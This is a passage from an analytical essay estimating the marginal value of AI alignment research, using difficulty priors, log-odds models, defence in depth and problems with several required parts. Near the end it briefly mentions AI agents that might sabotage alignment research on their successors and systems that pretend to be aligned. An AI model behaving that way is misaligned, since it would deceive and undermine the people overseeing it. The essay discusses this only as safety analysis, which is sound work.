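| 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
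| 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

These are the gains as judged before the work began. If people would have noticed a solution but have not found one, the gains double in the top row, rise by 19% where d equals s, and hardly change where d is twice s or more.

The bell curve with s = 2 is as high in the middle as a box five orders of magnitude wide. At the edge of that box, 2.5 orders from the centre, the gain is 2.7 points under the bell curve and 6 under the box. Just beyond the edge, the gain is zero under the box but still above 2 points under the bell curve. The box is therefore a tolerable substitute for someone this uncertain, as long as present effort lies inside it.

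With s = 1 it is a bad substitute. Moving the median from 100 times present effort to 1,000 times divides the gain by 1.9 when s = 2, but by 12 when s = 1. In general, a tenfold error in difficulty changes the gain by a factor of e^((d + ½) ÷ s²), so the width of the prior protects the estimate from such errors, and the logarithm alone does not.

Cotton-Barratt could reply that someone with s = 1 is too certain about the difficulty for his method to apply. That curve puts 38% of its probability in the middle factor of ten, above his test's 30% limit. The narrowest bell curve that passes has s of about 1.3. Its gain is 9.2 points at d = 0, 2.8 at d = 2 and 0.64 at d = 3, so even when people pass the test, their estimates of the gain can differ by a factor of 14 if they disagree about the median.

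Returns can also increase instead of diminishing. Under the box, each researcher-year is worth less than the one before it. Under the bell curve, this is true only while d is below 2.3 × s². With s = 1 and a median 1,000 times present effort, the next researcher-year is worth more than the last one, because the field is still approaching the range where success is plausible. For anyone who passes the 30% test, returns increase only if the median is more than about 8,000 times present effort.

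### When more uncertainty helps

In the table, a wider spread lowers the gain from 7.3 to 5.3 to 3.8 if the median is ten times present effort, but raises it from 0.13 to 1.9 to 2.4 if the median is 1,000 times present effort. This happens because widening a bell curve lowers it near the middle and raises it further out, with the switch at d = s. Greater uncertainty therefore reduces marginal value if the median is closer than s and increases it if the median is further away.

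Fin Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, worried about cases where uncertainty lowers the value of extra work. He sometimes hears the argument that the world is not on track to solve some problem in time, but a focused extra push would probably solve it, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on joining the push. He did not think people often make this mistake so explicitly, but he suspected that some overrate the chance that they, or their community, will determine whether the problem is solved.

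Suppose a field will reach 10,000 researcher-years by its deadline, the best guess of D is 15,000, and a push would add another 10,000. If D were certain to be 15,000, the push would raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. Under a bell curve with that median, it raises the chance by 12 percentage points if s = 1 and by 6 if s = 2. Treating the best guess as certain therefore overstates the push's value by a factor of 8 to 17.

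Moorhouse recommended a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they will probably make no difference to whether the problem is solved, but think the small chance that they will is enough to justify the effort. He also noted that the advice differs for someone who cares only about finishing one project of their own on a fixed budget. That person should prefer a project whose known cost just fits the budget to one with the same expected cost but far more uncertainty.

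Cotton-Barratt replied to the post that a point estimate can also understate the value of work. If the best guess implies that a problem will remain unsolved even with extra effort, that effort looks worthless, but the problem may be easier than the best guess. With a best guess of 1,000,000 researcher-years instead of 15,000, the same extra effort is worth nothing under the point estimate and about 4 percentage points under a bell curve with s = 2. Moorhouse agreed and said he should have mentioned this. This version of the mistake may be the more common one in alignment, since many people who despair of the problem start from a best guess that puts the work far beyond reach.

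Uncertainty about the total effort by the deadline has the same effect as uncertainty about difficulty. If the two are independent and the total has a spread of t, the combined spread is √(s² + t²). If s = 1 and the total is uncertain by a factor of three either way (t = 0.5), the combined spread is 1.12. At d = 3, that raises the gain per doubling from 0.13 to 0.29 points.

Moorhouse also showed that multiplying average estimates of scale, neglectedness and tractability can give the wrong answer. In the example, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but has a less than 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average reward is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, which suggests that an hour's attempt is worth $250. It is actually worth about $1, because the puzzle with the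 large reward is almost impossible to solve.

Research may remove a smaller share of the risk if alignment is hard than if it is easy. Suppose someone gives equal odds to an easy world and a hard one. In the easy world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and doubling the field removes 30% of that risk. In the hard world, the risk is 60% and a doubling removes 1% of it. A doubling lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in both worlds. Multiplying the average risk, 31%, by the average share removed, 15.5%, gives 4.8 points, which is eight times the correct figure.

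### Steam engines and the Apollo programme

Choosing d and s for alignment requires some idea of how large other efforts were. Chris Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, drew the possible difficulty of alignment as a scale with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP (the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve) and impossible. Roger's *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) adds person-years to the scale, mostly estimated by AI models.

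Roger estimated that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, counting only people whose main work was safety, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. For AI safety so far he gave 3,600 to 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. This range is wide because Claude and ChatGPT disagreed about how far to adjust the same published headcount. He could not find out why, so he kept the lowest and highest figures. He guessed that alignment work was 10% to 20% done. That puts the median at five to ten times present effort and the gain per doubling between about 5 and 9 points, for s between 1 and 2.

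Two people might agree that the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work. One has a median difficulty estimate of 21,000, the middle of the steam-engine range, and the other has a median of 3.5 million.

| | Steam-engine median | Apollo median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling, s = 1 (points) | 11.4 | 0.47 | 24 |
| Gain per doubling, s = 2 (points) | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

If two people disagree about how difficult AI safety is, their disagreement matters little when both are very uncertain, as Cotton-Barratt predicted, but more than almost any other input when both are fairly confident.

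Confidence about difficulty also changes which inputs need the most careful estimates. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher-year is worth 7.5 times as much if the field has done 3,600 researcher-years of work as if it has done 27,000. With the Apollo median and s = 2, the ratio is only 4.3. With s = 1, a researcher-year is worth about 20% less if the field has done 3,600, because the field is then further from the range where success becomes likely.

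These historical figures are weak guides to D. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment* objected that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the 1800s. Roger replied that his guess of how much is done rests mostly on progress in the last five years and so already allows for this. Both historical projects also succeeded, which biases the figures in the same way as McAleese's comparisons.

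The value of d also depends on the deadline, since the field will have done more work by then. At 25% growth a year, total effort rises about ninefold in ten years, which lowers d by nearly an order of magnitude. With s = 1, someone whose median is 1,000 times present effort would then put the gain per doubling at 1.5 percentage points at the deadline, compared with 0.13 today. But a researcher-year's share of total effort would be about a ninth of what it is now, so its value would rise by only about a fifth.

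### Two humps, and lumps at the ends

A single-peaked distribution describes some people's beliefs poorly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote that alignment could still easily be as hard as Apollo, that there was little evidence against this, and that he was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P vs NP. He described his view as close to the one labelled "Anthropic" in Olah's diagram. According to Roger, that curve has one peak between the steam engine and Apollo and another near "impossible".

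An invented example of such a belief gives a 50% chance to a steam-engine problem, 30% to an Apollo problem and 20% to an impossible one, with a narrow spread of s = 0.5 around each of the two solvable cases. The gain per doubling is 9.7 points at 10,000 researcher-years, 4.9 at 100,000 and 1.6 at 300,000, then rises to 4.0 at 1 million and 7.2 at 3.5 million. A field growing by 25% a year from 10,000 would reach the low point in about 15 years. A funder who assumed that today's gain would stay constant would expect far too much from the next several doublings, and one who measured the gain at the low point might give up just before it rose.

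The lump of probability on "impossible" scales every gain down in proportion, so a 20% lump turns a gain of 6 points into 4.8. A chance that present methods are already good enough has the same effect, because extra work is wasted in those cases too. If that chance is 30%, the 6 points become 4.2. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is impossible and someone who is 90% sure that it will turn out fine anyway should both cut the value of another researcher to a tenth.

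### Which tail matters

The upper tail holds the chance that a problem is far harder than expected. For a field that has not yet reached the median, stretching this tail matters only if it takes probability away from the lower half. If someone keeps the lower half of a bell curve and stretches the upper half to three times its width, the gain per doubling below the median stays the same. If the same stretch keeps the peak in place but takes probability from the lower half, only 25% of the probability lies below the peak instead of 50%, and the gain per doubling there is halved.

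The upper tail becomes important after long failure. Suppose someone expected alignment to take about 100 researcher-years, with s = 1, and the field has since spent 10,000 without success. Their bell curve now gives the next doubling a 53% chance of solving the problem, which is hard to believe after such a bad forecast. A Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, which has a similar hump but much thicker tails, gives it 12% and also narrowly passes the 30% test. The box, like the bell curve, gives the next doubling too high a chance near its top.

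The value of working on a problem that looks very hard depends mainly on the lower tail of the difficulty estimate, because success within the next few doublings would mean that the problem was much easier than people thought. At d = 3, the gain per doubling is 0.96 percentage points under the Cauchy distribution and 0.13 under the bell curve with s = 1. At d = 4, the figures are 0.56 and 0.004. A log-odds model, in which each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, has tails between these two. Nobody has the data to choose among such curves for alignment, which would require knowing how often problems that seemed to need 10,000 times more work turned out to need only twice as much.

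### How much tractability can vary

Cotton-Barratt's factor θ accounts for all of this by adjusting the box model's tractability for how plausible a solution is at present effort, and the log-normal gives θ a value. Suppose someone puts the median d orders of magnitude away and applies the box formula with a 50% chance of success by that point. The formula gives a gain of 15 ÷ d percentage points per doubling, and comparing this with the gain from the bell curve shows that θ depends only on the ratio of d to s.

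| d ÷ s | θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.001 |

In his fusion example, the median was a hundredfold away, which is two spreads when s = 1. His estimate of $22 for each extra dollar then falls to about $5. So he is right that the logarithm itself seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of ten, but the error it was supposed to limit can still enter through θ.

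Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued for a limit on how much overall tractability varies between problems. He considered conversations in which one person says that a cause is 300 times larger than another and a second replies that it may be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thought the reply was a very strong claim, though it sounds modest.

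Kwa defined tractability as the share of a problem, or the chance of solving it, that one doubling of resources gains, with a baseline of 10%. A problem ten times less tractable gains only 1% per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. He thought humanity would do much better than that even on very hard problems, such as founding a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely find important, neglected problems like that. Most problems should therefore gain between 1% and 100% per doubling. That range spans two orders of magnitude, compared with four on the solvability scale 80,000 Hours uses.

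Inferring the value of the next doubling from the value of a thousandfold increase assumes logarithmic returns. If d = 3 and s = 1, a thousand times the resources would give a 50% chance of success, which is five times the 10% required by Kwa's lower limit of 1 percentage point per doubling. But the first of those ten doublings adds only 0.2 points, while the last adds 12. The problem is tractable for a very large programme, but the next few recruits would barely improve the chance of success. With s = 2, the next doubling adds more than 1 point as long as the median difficulty is below about 6,000 times present effort.

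Kwa listed such departures among his exceptions, along with problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to attack. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. A commenter remarked that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had similarly said it saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of alignment. Someone who accepts this view should give θ a very low value, whatever D turns out to be.

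Roger disagrees about what kind of problem alignment is. He estimated that P vs NP had taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years and might take 6,000 to 60,000 in total, about as much as steam-engine safety. He thinks P vs NP is harder because few people can do the work and it may need ideas that more money wouldn't produce any faster. He expects alignment to be more like nuclear or aviation safety, where people add precautions layer by layer, although he can't rule out that some essential idea is missing. If he is right, θ is probably not tiny, since people can already do useful work.

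Part of the dispute was about a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. One participant in the discussion under Kwa's post thought the student probably had more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, even if the problem looked hard, because they might find a trick. Another thought a chance below 1% was reasonable, since the student would have used up every tool they knew. The first participant later became less sure, but thought a whole field was less likely to get stuck, because its members can learn new material and try many more things. That seems right for alignment as long as researchers keep producing new approaches, but less so if most newcomers join the existing ones.

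Another commenter described the logarithmic model as essentially a prior for people who don't know how a problem is structured, which they should drop once they do. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have helped, because neither sum could supply billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

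The hundredfold range is also easy to misuse when people can choose how broadly to define a problem. Suppose someone widens "keep the next generation of AI systems under control" to "make all future AI safe", which raises the stakes a thousandfold. If they assume that tractability fell by at most a hundredfold, the same work now appears at least ten times as valuable. But the work may have no effect on the added part of the problem, in which case tractability also fell a thousandfold.

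### Conclusions that hold under every prior

For a problem that people think is far from solved, the gain per doubling has an upper limit but can be close to zero. If the curve of belief rises all the way from present effort to the median, it is lowest at present effort, and the range between those points holds at most half of the probability. The gain per doubling is then at most 15 ÷ d points, the same figure as the box formula gives. Every prior tried here stays within that limit, though the one with two humps comes close to it. A curve with a sharp spike at present effort could exceed it. Someone who thinks that alignment probably needs a thousand times more work than it has had should therefore claim at most 5 points for the next doubling, but could consistently claim almost none.

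The prior affects the case for a much larger field less than it affects the value of one more researcher. The immediate tenfold expansion of the technical field discussed earlier would cost about $54 billion extra over ten years. The table shows how much it would raise the chance of a solution, and how much a solution must be worth for the expansion to pay for itself.

| Prior | Points added | Break-even value of a solution |
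|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine median, s = 1 | 32 | $170 billion |
| Apollo median, s = 2 | 13 | $410 billion |
| Apollo median, s = 1 | 9 | $570 billion |
| Apollo median, s = 0.5 | 0.7 | $8 trillion |

With s = 1, replacing the steam-engine median with the Apollo median cuts the value of the next researcher at the deadline by a factor of about 11, but cuts the value of a tenfold expansion by a factor of only 3.4. The expansion loses less value because it is large enough to reach the steeper part of the curve.

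At Jurkovic's $40 million per microdoom, a solution that averted certain catastrophe would be worth $40 trillion, so the expansion is worth its cost under all four priors. For someone who puts the risk without a solution at 10%, the solution is worth $4 trillion, and the expansion is worth its cost under every prior except the narrowest. Holding that prior requires confidence that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem to within a factor of about three either way, and few people who work on the problem claim to know its size that well.

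## Solved-or-unsolved models and gradual risk reduction

A difficulty prior assumes a threshold problem, in which effort helps only once it reaches the difficulty D. In the gradual formulation, each unit of effort makes a catastrophe slightly less likely or less severe, and the problem is never completely solved. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* uses a gradual formula.

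Both formulations can produce the same curve of expected risk against effort. Suppose catastrophe is certain unless the field solves the invented problem, whose difficulty could be anything from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of effort adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a solution, so a field that reaches 1,000 researcher-years by the deadline has a 40% chance of success. In a gradual version, each doubling beyond 10 researcher-years reliably removes 6 points of risk, so 1,000 researcher-years lower the risk from 100% to 60%. Humanity's chance of survival is 40% in both versions. A funder who had to commit the whole budget in advance and learned nothing before the deadline would have no reason to care which version was true.

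### Where the two formulations part

Funders learn things before the deadline and can change their plans. Suppose the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and still has time to double it. In the gradual version, the next doubling removes 6 points of risk, like every doubling before it. In the threshold version, there is a 40% chance that the field has already succeeded and the next doubling is worth nothing. There is a 60% chance that it has not yet succeeded, and then the next doubling removes 10 points. The average is still 6 points, but a funder who can see whether the field has succeeded should stop if it has and spend more if it hasn't.

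A final increase in research effort can be worth far more if alignment is a threshold problem than if risk falls gradually. If researchers learned at 1,000 researcher-years that D was below 2,000, doubling the effort would raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. In the gradual version, no such discovery is possible, and a final doubling removes the same 6 percentage points of risk as the one before it but takes twice as much work. Evidence about how close the field is to a solution is therefore valuable in the threshold version, and a funder might reasonably hold money back until it appears. Holding money back for this reason makes little sense if risk falls gradually.

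The formulations also value unfinished work differently. If D is 1,000 and the money runs out at 500, the field has removed 34 points of risk in the gradual version and none in the threshold version. A failed threshold project can still produce knowledge, such as which approaches did not work. That knowledge helps a later attempt at fusion, but alignment researchers may not get a later attempt if catastrophe comes at the deadline.

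Success in one area can raise the estimated chance of success in another if both depend on the same hidden difficulty, as all approaches do in Wu's model. Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that researchers in each of two areas have a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Success in one area then raises the estimated chance of success in the other from 50% to 82%.

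Luck in one area can also change the value of work in another. If either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, success with one makes the other less important. A safeguard that halves the risk removes 50 percentage points when the risk is 100%, but only 5 if another safeguard has already cut the risk to 10%. If a safe system needs both parts, success with one makes the other more important.

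### The hidden-difficulty model

Some problems lie between the two formulations, because effort gradually raises the chance of an outcome that either happens or does not. Fin Moorhouse presents a model of such problems in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). Cotton-Barratt had the original idea, and Carlo Leonardo Attubato contributed the formal model.

Moorhouse gives the example of a campaign for a city council bill. In one scenario, the council members are undecided, and the campaigner gives the bill even odds. In another, the mayor has already taken a firm position that most members will follow, but the campaigner does not know which side the mayor is on and again gives the bill even odds. Lobbying the members looks much less useful in the second scenario, because the result is probably already settled.

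The model measures chances in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Even odds have a log-odds of zero, a 90% chance is about 2.2, and a 10% chance is about −2.2. It assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(B + αE))),

where B is the log-odds at the expected level of effort, E is any extra effort, and α is how far one unit of effort shifts the log-odds. (This α has nothing to do with the shape parameter of the Pareto distribution.) A unit of effort always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but that amount is worth more percentage points in the middle of the scale than at the ends. The slope of the curve, which Moorhouse calls movability, is

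α × p × (1 − p).

The factor p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A unit of effort therefore achieves about 25 times as much on a problem with a 50% chance of success as on one with a 1% chance.

A threshold model can justify the fixed shift in log-odds. Suppose researchers succeed if the quality of their work exceeds some threshold, and luck makes that quality vary according to a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. If extra effort moves the centre of the distribution by a fixed amount, it also shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, wherever the threshold is.

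If someone is unsure what p is, they need the average of p × (1 − p) over everything it might be. That is the average of p minus the average of p². The average of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so expected movability is

α × (mean × (1 − mean) − variance).

For a given mean, uncertainty about the true chance can only lower the expected value of effort. The table applies the formula to five beliefs, each with a mean of 50%.

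| Belief about the chance of success | Variance | Average of p × (1 − p) | Cut in movability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard U-shaped distribution for someone with little information | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Even in log-odds, from 10,000 to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour | 0.196 | 0.054 | 78% |
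| Half a chance of 5%, half a chance of 95% | 0.203 | 0.048 | 81% |

A project that shifts the log-odds by 0.1 raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points for someone who is sure the chance is 50%, but by about 0.5 points for someone who holds the belief in the last row.

### The cut for flourishing and for survival

Moorhouse applied the model to flourishing, which he defines as reaching a mostly great future, given that humanity survives. He imagined running many slightly different copies of today's civilisation and asking what share of the surviving ones would flourish. His best guess puts most of the weight close to zero, perhaps 10% on a share between 10% and 95%, and a small amount near 100%. The movability of flourishing is about 60% lower under this belief than under certainty that the chance of flourishing equals the mean of this distribution.

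He was surprised that the cut was so small, given that his distribution made the outcome look almost predetermined. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone sees a 90% chance that success is impossible and a 10% chance that its probability is 50%. Their mean probability of success is 5%, and their average of p × (1 − p) is 0.025, compared with 0.0475 for someone certain that the probability is 5%. The cut is only 47% because effort is already fairly ineffective at a certain 5%, and because it is so effective in the one case in ten where the probability is 50%.

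All the value of effort in that example comes from the evenly balanced worlds, so people should choose work that would help in those worlds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives similar advice to people who are pessimistic about alignment. It suggests spending most of one's time looking for exceptionally talented researchers, policies that buy more time, or an alignment strategy that might work.

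Survival gets a smaller cut because Moorhouse thinks we know more about it. He cites nuclear near misses as evidence that survival was never guaranteed. But humanity knows it can survive at present levels of technology, so he finds it easy to describe a future in which technological progress mostly stalls and people live on. His distribution for survival has a lower variance and a less extreme mean than his distribution for flourishing. Including uncertainty makes survival look about twice as promising relative to flourishing as it did before, which implies a cut of roughly 20%.

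This argument is weaker for alignment than for survival in general. Near misses with nuclear weapons are weak evidence about whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves, and stalled progress would avoid the alignment problem instead of solving it. Someone with no comparable evidence about alignment should probably apply a cut larger than 20%.

The model also depends on α, which is unknown for alignment and could vary enormously between problems. A problem with a tiny chance of success can still be worth working on if α is high. The formula for expected movability also assumes that α is unrelated to p. If effort shifts the log-odds in easy worlds but does nothing in hard ones, the belief in the last row of the table loses about half of its remaining movability.

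A reader of *Is flourishing predetermined?*, a forum post summarising the article, objected to treating flourishing as a single outcome. The reader pointed out that the future could hold ten billion people on Earth for a billion years, settlement of one galaxy, or settlement of many, and thought that these possibilities spanned about 60 orders of magnitude, in which case flourishing would also come in degrees.

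### How the model fits with logarithmic returns

Moorhouse finds that uncertainty always lowers the value of effort. In an earlier result, however, widening a bell curve over difficulty from s = 1 to s = 2 raises the gain per doubling when the median difficulty is 1,000 times present effort. The results differ because Moorhouse compares beliefs that all have the same mean chance of success, whereas widening that bell curve also raises the chance that present effort is enough, from 0.1% to 7%.

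His cut should not be applied to an estimate from the box model, which already includes uncertainty about difficulty. To see why, suppose that success and failure are equally likely at effort M, and that each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of success by 2^k. If k is small, the chance of success rises slowly over many doublings, which is close to the gradual formulation. If k is very large, the chance jumps from almost zero to almost 100% as effort passes M, so M becomes the threshold D.

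Now suppose that belief about M is log-uniform over a range of width w on the natural-logarithm scale. The log-odds of success are then spread evenly over a range of width k × w. Over such a wide, flat range the average of p × (1 − p) is 1 ÷ (k × w), because the area under the curve of p × (1 − p) against log-odds is exactly one. Each doubling of effort adds 0.69 × k to the log-odds, so the expected gain per doubling is

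0.69 × k × 1 ÷ (k × w) = 0.69 ÷ w.

This is the formula for the box model, and k has dropped out. Returns are logarithmic well inside the range, and for the invented problem they are 6 points per doubling whether the chance of success rises gradually or all at once. A larger k polarises belief, which lowers the value of each unit of log-odds, but each doubling also adds more units, and the two effects cancel. The cut is therefore needed when estimating α directly, but not when estimating the gain per doubling directly.

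### The case for all or nothing

People who treat alignment as all-or-nothing often argue that a catastrophe would be irreversible, so developers would have to succeed on the first attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of this argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), using an analogy to computer security. A fictional security expert in the piece says that when a system is new and must withstand adversaries, most developers should plan for what to do after their first attempt fails. Developers cannot make such a plan if the first failure kills everyone.

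The expert puts the drone project's odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks that careful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That multiplies the chance of success by five but adds only 0.0004 percentage points, whereas the investor had hoped that more hard work would add ten. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. Yudkowsky uses the logistic curve to argue for abandoning hopeless projects.

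His other argument concerns partial results. Developers can fix every bug that appears in ordinary testing and still release software with holes that appear only when someone looks for them. The expert adds that robustness cannot be added afterwards, because an attacker can exploit anything in the system that the designers overlooked. If misaligned AI systems behave like attackers, a method that removes most visible bad behaviour could leave the chance of catastrophe almost unchanged. MIRI's current demand to halt AI development until someone solves alignment fits this view.

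### The case for degrees

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call the search for one extremely dependable solution the "unitary model" of AI safety. They doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, partly because fallible people have to write the code and build the hardware. They prefer defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries work this way.

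Defence in depth has several supporters. OpenAI names it as a core principle of its approach to safety. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, argued in 2025 that such research is best seen as one layer among several. Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its technical approach explicitly appeals to the idea, but to address people misusing AI rather than AI systems that are themselves misaligned. Roger's 2026 comparison of alignment with nuclear and aviation safety also supports this view.

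Dung and Mai illustrate the benefit with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10%, the same as for a single safeguard, if they are perfectly correlated.

Even a little correlation between safeguard failures removes most of the benefit of using several safeguards. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all of them at once, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, however many there are.

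| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

The second safeguard is almost as valuable as it would be without the shared cause, but later ones barely help. Progress is gradual until only the shared cause is left, and removing that may itself be a threshold problem.

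To judge how much the failure modes of current alignment techniques overlap, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as very rapid progress in AI or systems that pretend to be aligned. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all take few resources to apply to today's models, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system generalises from its training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble the training.

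The most complementary pair was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and modifies the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together they cover almost every condition on the list, though both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and uncertain. It rests on their reasoning about each technique, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice.

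### What the dispute turns on

Alignment is not necessarily all-or-nothing just because a catastrophe would be irreversible. A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but each improvement in maintenance or pilot training makes one less likely. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the claim that partial measures hardly change the chance of catastrophe, because an intelligent system would find any remaining hole. This is plausible for systems far more capable than the people overseeing them, but less so for today's systems. Alignment could therefore come in degrees at first and become more like a threshold problem as AI improves.

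The value of reducing risk also depends on how many occasions there are for a catastrophe. Suppose there will be 1,000 independent occasions. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.004%. It rises to 37% if the risk per occasion is 0.1%, and to 90% if it is 0.01%. Cutting the risk per occasion from 10% to 1% therefore barely improves the chance of survival, while the next two tenfold cuts provide about 90% of the possible gain. Steady progress on the safety of each system can thus look like a threshold in humanity's chance of surviving all of them. If there were only one dangerous occasion, the first cut would be the most valuable.

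Dung and Mai recommend that researchers prioritize techniques whose failures are unrelated to those of the leading techniques, even if the new ones are less reliable on their own. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time lowers the overall failure rate to 3%. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but always together with the first, leaves the rate at 10%.

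## Problems that must all be solved

A safe AI system may need several separate results before the deadline, none of which can replace another. This differs from safeguards that back each other up, where one that works can be enough. If the needed results are independent, the first doublings of effort add very little to the chance of getting them all, and later doublings add much more.

### The product of the parts

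Suppose a problem has n parts whose difficulties are independent, and the field puts z researcher-years into each. The chance of solving all of them is the product of the separate chances. If every part has the same box prior, with lower bound x and width w, the product is

(ln(z/x) ÷ w)^n.

The slope of this curve is the gain from one more researcher-year on every part:

n × (ln(z/x))^(n − 1) ÷ (w^n × z).

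With a single part, the top of this fraction is constant, so the slope falls as 1/z and returns are logarithmic. With several parts, the top grows with effort too. The second derivative has the same sign as (n − 1) − ln(z/x), so returns increase until

z = x × e^(n − 1)

and diminish after that. The turning point comes when effort per part reaches about 2.7 times the lower bound for two parts, 7.4 times for three and 55 times for five.

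As an example, take five parts, each log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with effort split evenly between them.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance that all five are solved | Added by the next doubling (points) | Added by the next researcher-year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.7 | 0.00061 |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 5.3 | 0.00059 |
| 100,000 | 38% | 21 | 0.00025 |

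For a single problem with the same prior, each doubling of effort would add 7.5 points, and the marginal value of a researcher-year would fall tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. With five parts, an extra researcher-year adds about as much after 10,000 researcher-years of work as after 1,000. This value peaks at 0.0007 points when total effort is about 2,700 researcher-years.

This strengthens the case for a large programme over a small one. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years adds 6 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 32. The second expansion takes ten times as many researcher-years, but each adds, on average, more than half as much as one in the first. Under logarithmic returns, each would add only a tenth as much.

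### When researchers can move on

An even split wastes effort because people keep working on parts they have already solved. If researchers can tell when a part is finished and move to the others, the total effort needed is the sum of the five difficulties instead of five times the hardest one. This reduces the effort needed for a 50% chance of success from 150,000 researcher-years to about 43,000.

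The hardest part makes up most of that sum. Its median difficulty is about 30,000 researcher-years, and there is about a one in four chance that it needs more than ten times as much work as the next hardest. A budget of 1,000 researcher-years has a 3% chance of being enough for the hardest part alone. The chance that it is enough for all five parts is about 1.5%, which is four times the chance when the budget is split evenly among them.

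One part can hold nearly all of the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt warned. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 researcher-years into each of the five parts and solved four of them. The last part must need more than 1,000 researcher-years in total, and the median estimate for it is now 10,000. The field has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

Even so, the four solutions greatly raise the value of further work. Another 1,000 researcher-years on the last part has a 15% chance of solving the whole problem. If none of the five parts had been solved after the same 5,000 researcher-years, another 1,000 on each would have a 0.008% chance. Two fields that have received the same total effort can therefore offer a funder very different returns.

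An outsider may not know how many parts of a problem have been solved. Davidson faced this uncertainty when he extended his AGI forecasts to a case in which researchers must achieve several goals, in parallel or in sequence. This mainly lowered the chance of AGI in the first decades of research. His estimates for 2036 stayed about the same, because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already achieved by 2020.

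Moving on too early is also a risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents help with the research needed to align their successors. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a solution, but the paper focuses on research that looks compelling and contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. This can happen because much alignment work consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded.

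The risk of a hidden fatal error grows when several problems must all be solved. If each of five apparent solutions has an independent 5% chance of hiding a fatal error, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The product formula leaves out this risk, as do the formulas for a single problem. Having some people keep checking the finished parts would slow the field down, but for alignment that may well be justified.

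### O-rings and neglected parts

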